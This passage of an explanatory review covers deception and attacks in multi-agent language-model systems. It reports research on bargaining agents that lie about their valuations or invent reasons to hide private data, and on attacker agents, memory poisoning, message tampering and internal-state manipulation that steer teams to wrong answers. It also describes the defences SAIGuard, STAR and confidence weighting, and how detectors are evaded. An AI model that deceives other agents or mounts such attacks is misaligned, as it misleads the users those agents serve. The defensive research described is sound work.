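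Agents can deceive each other even when they are not competing, as the aligned agents in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* did. They may also lie to keep a secret. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that act for different users and are instructed to cooperate. When others press an agent for a reason that would reveal private information, it often has to reveal the information or invent a different reason.

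Models differ in how large their lies are, which a count of lies does not show. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) counts a bargaining agent as lying if it overstates its valuation by more than 10%. Only 6% of Claude Opus 4.7's lies and 1% of Llama 3.3 70B's exceeded the truth by more than 200 points, while some other models told much larger lies. A receiver that discounts every claim by the same amount would be too suspicious of some models and too trusting of others.

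### Revealing the private information

If agents lie about their private values, one remedy is to show those values to both sides. In the most recent of these experiments, from November 2026, Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one condition, agents learned only how the others ranked the goods or where they stood in the order of values. In another, they learned the exact values.

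Showing agents each other's exact values helped some models and hurt others. When two agents traded two kinds of goods, Claude Sonnet 5's realised gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, while GPT-6 Sol's fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1% and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers who knew the buyers' values asked for more, and most models' buyers offered less, so profitable trades failed. Disclosure prevents agents from lying about their values, but it also shows each side how much it can demand.

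The agents' messages made up for some of the missing information. Allowing twelve messages instead of two raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when traders knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. At least some of what these self-interested agents wrote must therefore have been useful to the other side.

Receivers sometimes caught misleading claims. In one conversation, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they reached a fairer deal. In another, a Gemini model rejected GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed and secured the best trade available. These two examples do not show how often such claims succeed.

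### How false claims spread through a team

In many cooperative teams, agents discuss a question in rounds and then vote. Each agent reads its neighbours' latest answers before writing its next one. If an honest agent accepts a false claim, it repeats the claim in its own words, and later agents receive it from a source no attacker controls. The honest votes are no longer independent, so a majority vote is less reliable even if most agents are honest.

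Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tested teams of five agents, two of which an attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the team to choose a particular wrong answer. After three rounds of discussion, the agents voted. The questions covered general knowledge, common sense and logic, with 400 of each. The table shows the average share that the teams answered correctly:

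| Model | Two attackers working separately | Two attackers coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| All three | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Coordination between attackers increased the harm mainly for GPT-5-Nano. The difference may have been small for other models partly because even the separate attackers argued for the same wrong answer.

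The low scores are partly due to the attackers' votes. With two votes fixed on one wrong answer, all three honest agents must be right to outvote them. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right in only 73% of cases, even if no agent changes its answer. Luo and colleagues report no results without attackers, so the table does not separate the effect of the votes from that of persuasion. But accuracy with Qwen-Plus declined from round to round, which suggests that the discussion itself also reduced accuracy.

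The effect of who talks to whom depends on the attack. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, ran teams of eight agents on GPT-4o-mini, with three attack points in each team. This is how often two of their attacks succeeded against undefended teams:

| Attack | Chain | Tree | Star | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information in agents' memory | 40.3% | 56.9% | 60.6% | 46.9% |
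| Altered messages between agents | 20.9% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 14.4% |

The star arrangement was the most vulnerable when the attacker corrupted agents' memories and the least vulnerable when the attacker altered messages. Averaged over all four attacks, success rates ranged only from 33% to 36% across the arrangements.

More links can also spread a false claim faster. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested attackers that steered teams running on Llama-3.1-8B towards a wrong answer. By the last round, the attacks had succeeded in 18% of cases when the agents were linked in a chain and 48% when every agent received messages from every other. Extra links can therefore hurt agents that adopt each other's conclusions, even though they protect agents that compare separate observations.

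### Agents that exchange internal states

In some newer systems, one model passes its internal calculations directly to the next instead of sending text. This saves the work of writing and reading messages, but people and text filters can no longer inspect what the agents exchange.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, tested a team of four agents running on Qwen3-4B. The attacker had access to the system's internals and could alter one agent's state or the data it passed on. It could not change the prompts, the model or the final agent. Its goal was to make the team fail on tasks it would otherwise solve:

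| Task | No attack | Most damaging change to an agent's own state | Most damaging change to what it passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.0% | 19.5% | 2.7% |
| Multiple-choice science | 91.0% | 40.2% | 0.0% |
| Programming | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Random guessing would get some multiple-choice answers right, so a score of zero suggests the attack steered the team away from the correct answers. These are the worst results from a search over many settings, and simpler versions of the attack did much less damage. The risk comes from someone who controls the computers or software that connect the agents. An outside agent that can only send messages could not carry out this attack.

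### Simulating a message before delivery

Researchers have tested the following three defences on small or older models, so it is unclear how well they would work with the strongest models of late 2026.

SAIGuard, which Shi and colleagues developed, estimates what a message would do to a team before any agent acts on it:

1. It converts each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers, and adds the new message to the recipient's list.
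2. A small neural network that follows the links between agents estimates how the message would change the team's state over the next two rounds.
3. Another network, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the estimated states. It does this badly when they are unlike anything in its training.
4. If the error for any agent or for the whole team exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message. If someone altered it on the way, SAIGuard asks the honest sender to write it again.

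Across four kinds of attack and four arrangements of agents, the defence SAIGuard reduced the attackers' success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%. The best earlier defence tested reduced it to 16.5%. SAIGuard also raised the share of tasks the teams completed correctly from 63.8% to 89.8%. These results come mainly from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but SAIGuard also did better than the other defences with newer open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

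On the memory attack, SAIGuard was nearly as accurate without its simulation. With the simulation, 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of all harmful messages. Without the simulation, these figures were 95.2% and 96.7%.

False alarms would matter more where attacks are rare. Assuming three in eight messages in that test were harmful, SAIGuard wrongly flagged about 1% of honest ones. At the same error rates, if one message in a thousand were harmful, about nine in ten alarms would be false. A lower threshold catches more attacks but stops more honest messages. Shi and colleagues found that detection stayed fairly stable across a middle range of thresholds.

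SAIGuard reads only text, so it can miss attacks in images or sound. Zhang and colleagues show that attackers can evade detectors that judge messages by how similar their text is to normal messages, and SAIGuard also starts from a numerical summary of the text. Shi and colleagues tested it with attacks from existing benchmarks, without adapting them to SAIGuard. Its low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that it would stop an attacker that knows how it works.

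### Correcting a message sentence by sentence

A false message may contain useful facts as well. Luo and colleagues' defence, Sentence-Level Trustworthiness Analysis and Rectification (STAR), tries to keep those facts and correct the rest:

1. A language model reads an agent's answer one sentence at a time. It marks each sentence as true or false, gives its confidence in that judgement, and writes a correction for anything it considers false.
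2. STAR adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences to get a suspicion score for the agent.
3. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR puts the corrections into the agent's message before its neighbours use it.
4. STAR leaves suspicious agents out of the final vote.

STAR raised the average share of correct answers in the five-agent teams from 33% to 70%. The teams scored 64% with corrections but no exclusion from the vote, and 45% with exclusion but no corrections, so correcting the discussion mattered much more than removing votes. STAR also worked in teams of seven agents with three attackers.

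The corrections may have helped partly because the checker receives the question and can supply the right answer, which makes it an extra team member that no attacker controls. This works for general knowledge, but a checker cannot verify whether route A is blocked or how much a seller would accept. STAR therefore gives little protection against lies about private observations, which are the hardest lies for a receiver to detect.

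STAR roughly doubled the amount of text that the models had to process, from about 17,700 to 36,000 tokens per question. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Luo and colleagues report that STAR caught more than 70% of malicious agents in every setting, but not how many honest agents it wrongly accused. A single mistaken judgement can be enough to exclude an agent, so longer answers are riskier for honest agents. If the checker wrongly rejected 2% of true sentences with enough confidence to trigger an accusation, it would accuse an honest agent in 6% of three-sentence answers and 33% of twenty-sentence ones.

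STAR was weakest on logic questions. With GPT-5-Nano and coordinated attackers, it scored 41%, compared with 52% for G-Safeguard, an earlier defence that isolates suspicious agents. This may be because an argument can be wrong even if each of its sentences is true.

### Weighting a message by the model's confidence

A language model chooses each token from a set of possible ones, and the probabilities it assigns to them show how certain it is. Zhang and colleagues use this as a sign of reliability:

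1. For each token in a message, the defence calculates how widely the model spread its probabilities.
2. It averages the most uncertain tokens and converts the result into a confidence score.
3. It either withholds messages with low scores or attaches the score and tells the receiver to give uncertain messages less weight.

They tested the defence on general knowledge, school mathematics and a set of harder reasoning tasks. The table shows the average accuracy over all three, with and without attacks designed to look like normal discussion:

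| Model | No attack, no defence | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 72.8% | 45.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 83.7% | 69.1% | 77.2% |

The defence recovered about 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. In honest teams, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 percentage points on any one task, and in several cases accuracy improved.

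The main weakness of using confidence to detect attackers is that the signal fades as agents repeat each other. Without filtering, a measure of how well confidence separated attackers from honest agents fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. When the defence withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the measure was 0.75 in the third round. The signal also faded faster in teams with more links. If a team waits for clear evidence of an attack before filtering messages, that evidence may therefore disappear.

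The defence also needs access to the sender's token probabilities. A team that runs all its own agents can get these, but an agent from another company could report any confidence score. Even a genuine score measures the probability the model gave its words, not whether they are true, so a seller agent that deliberately states a false price limit may still receive a high score.
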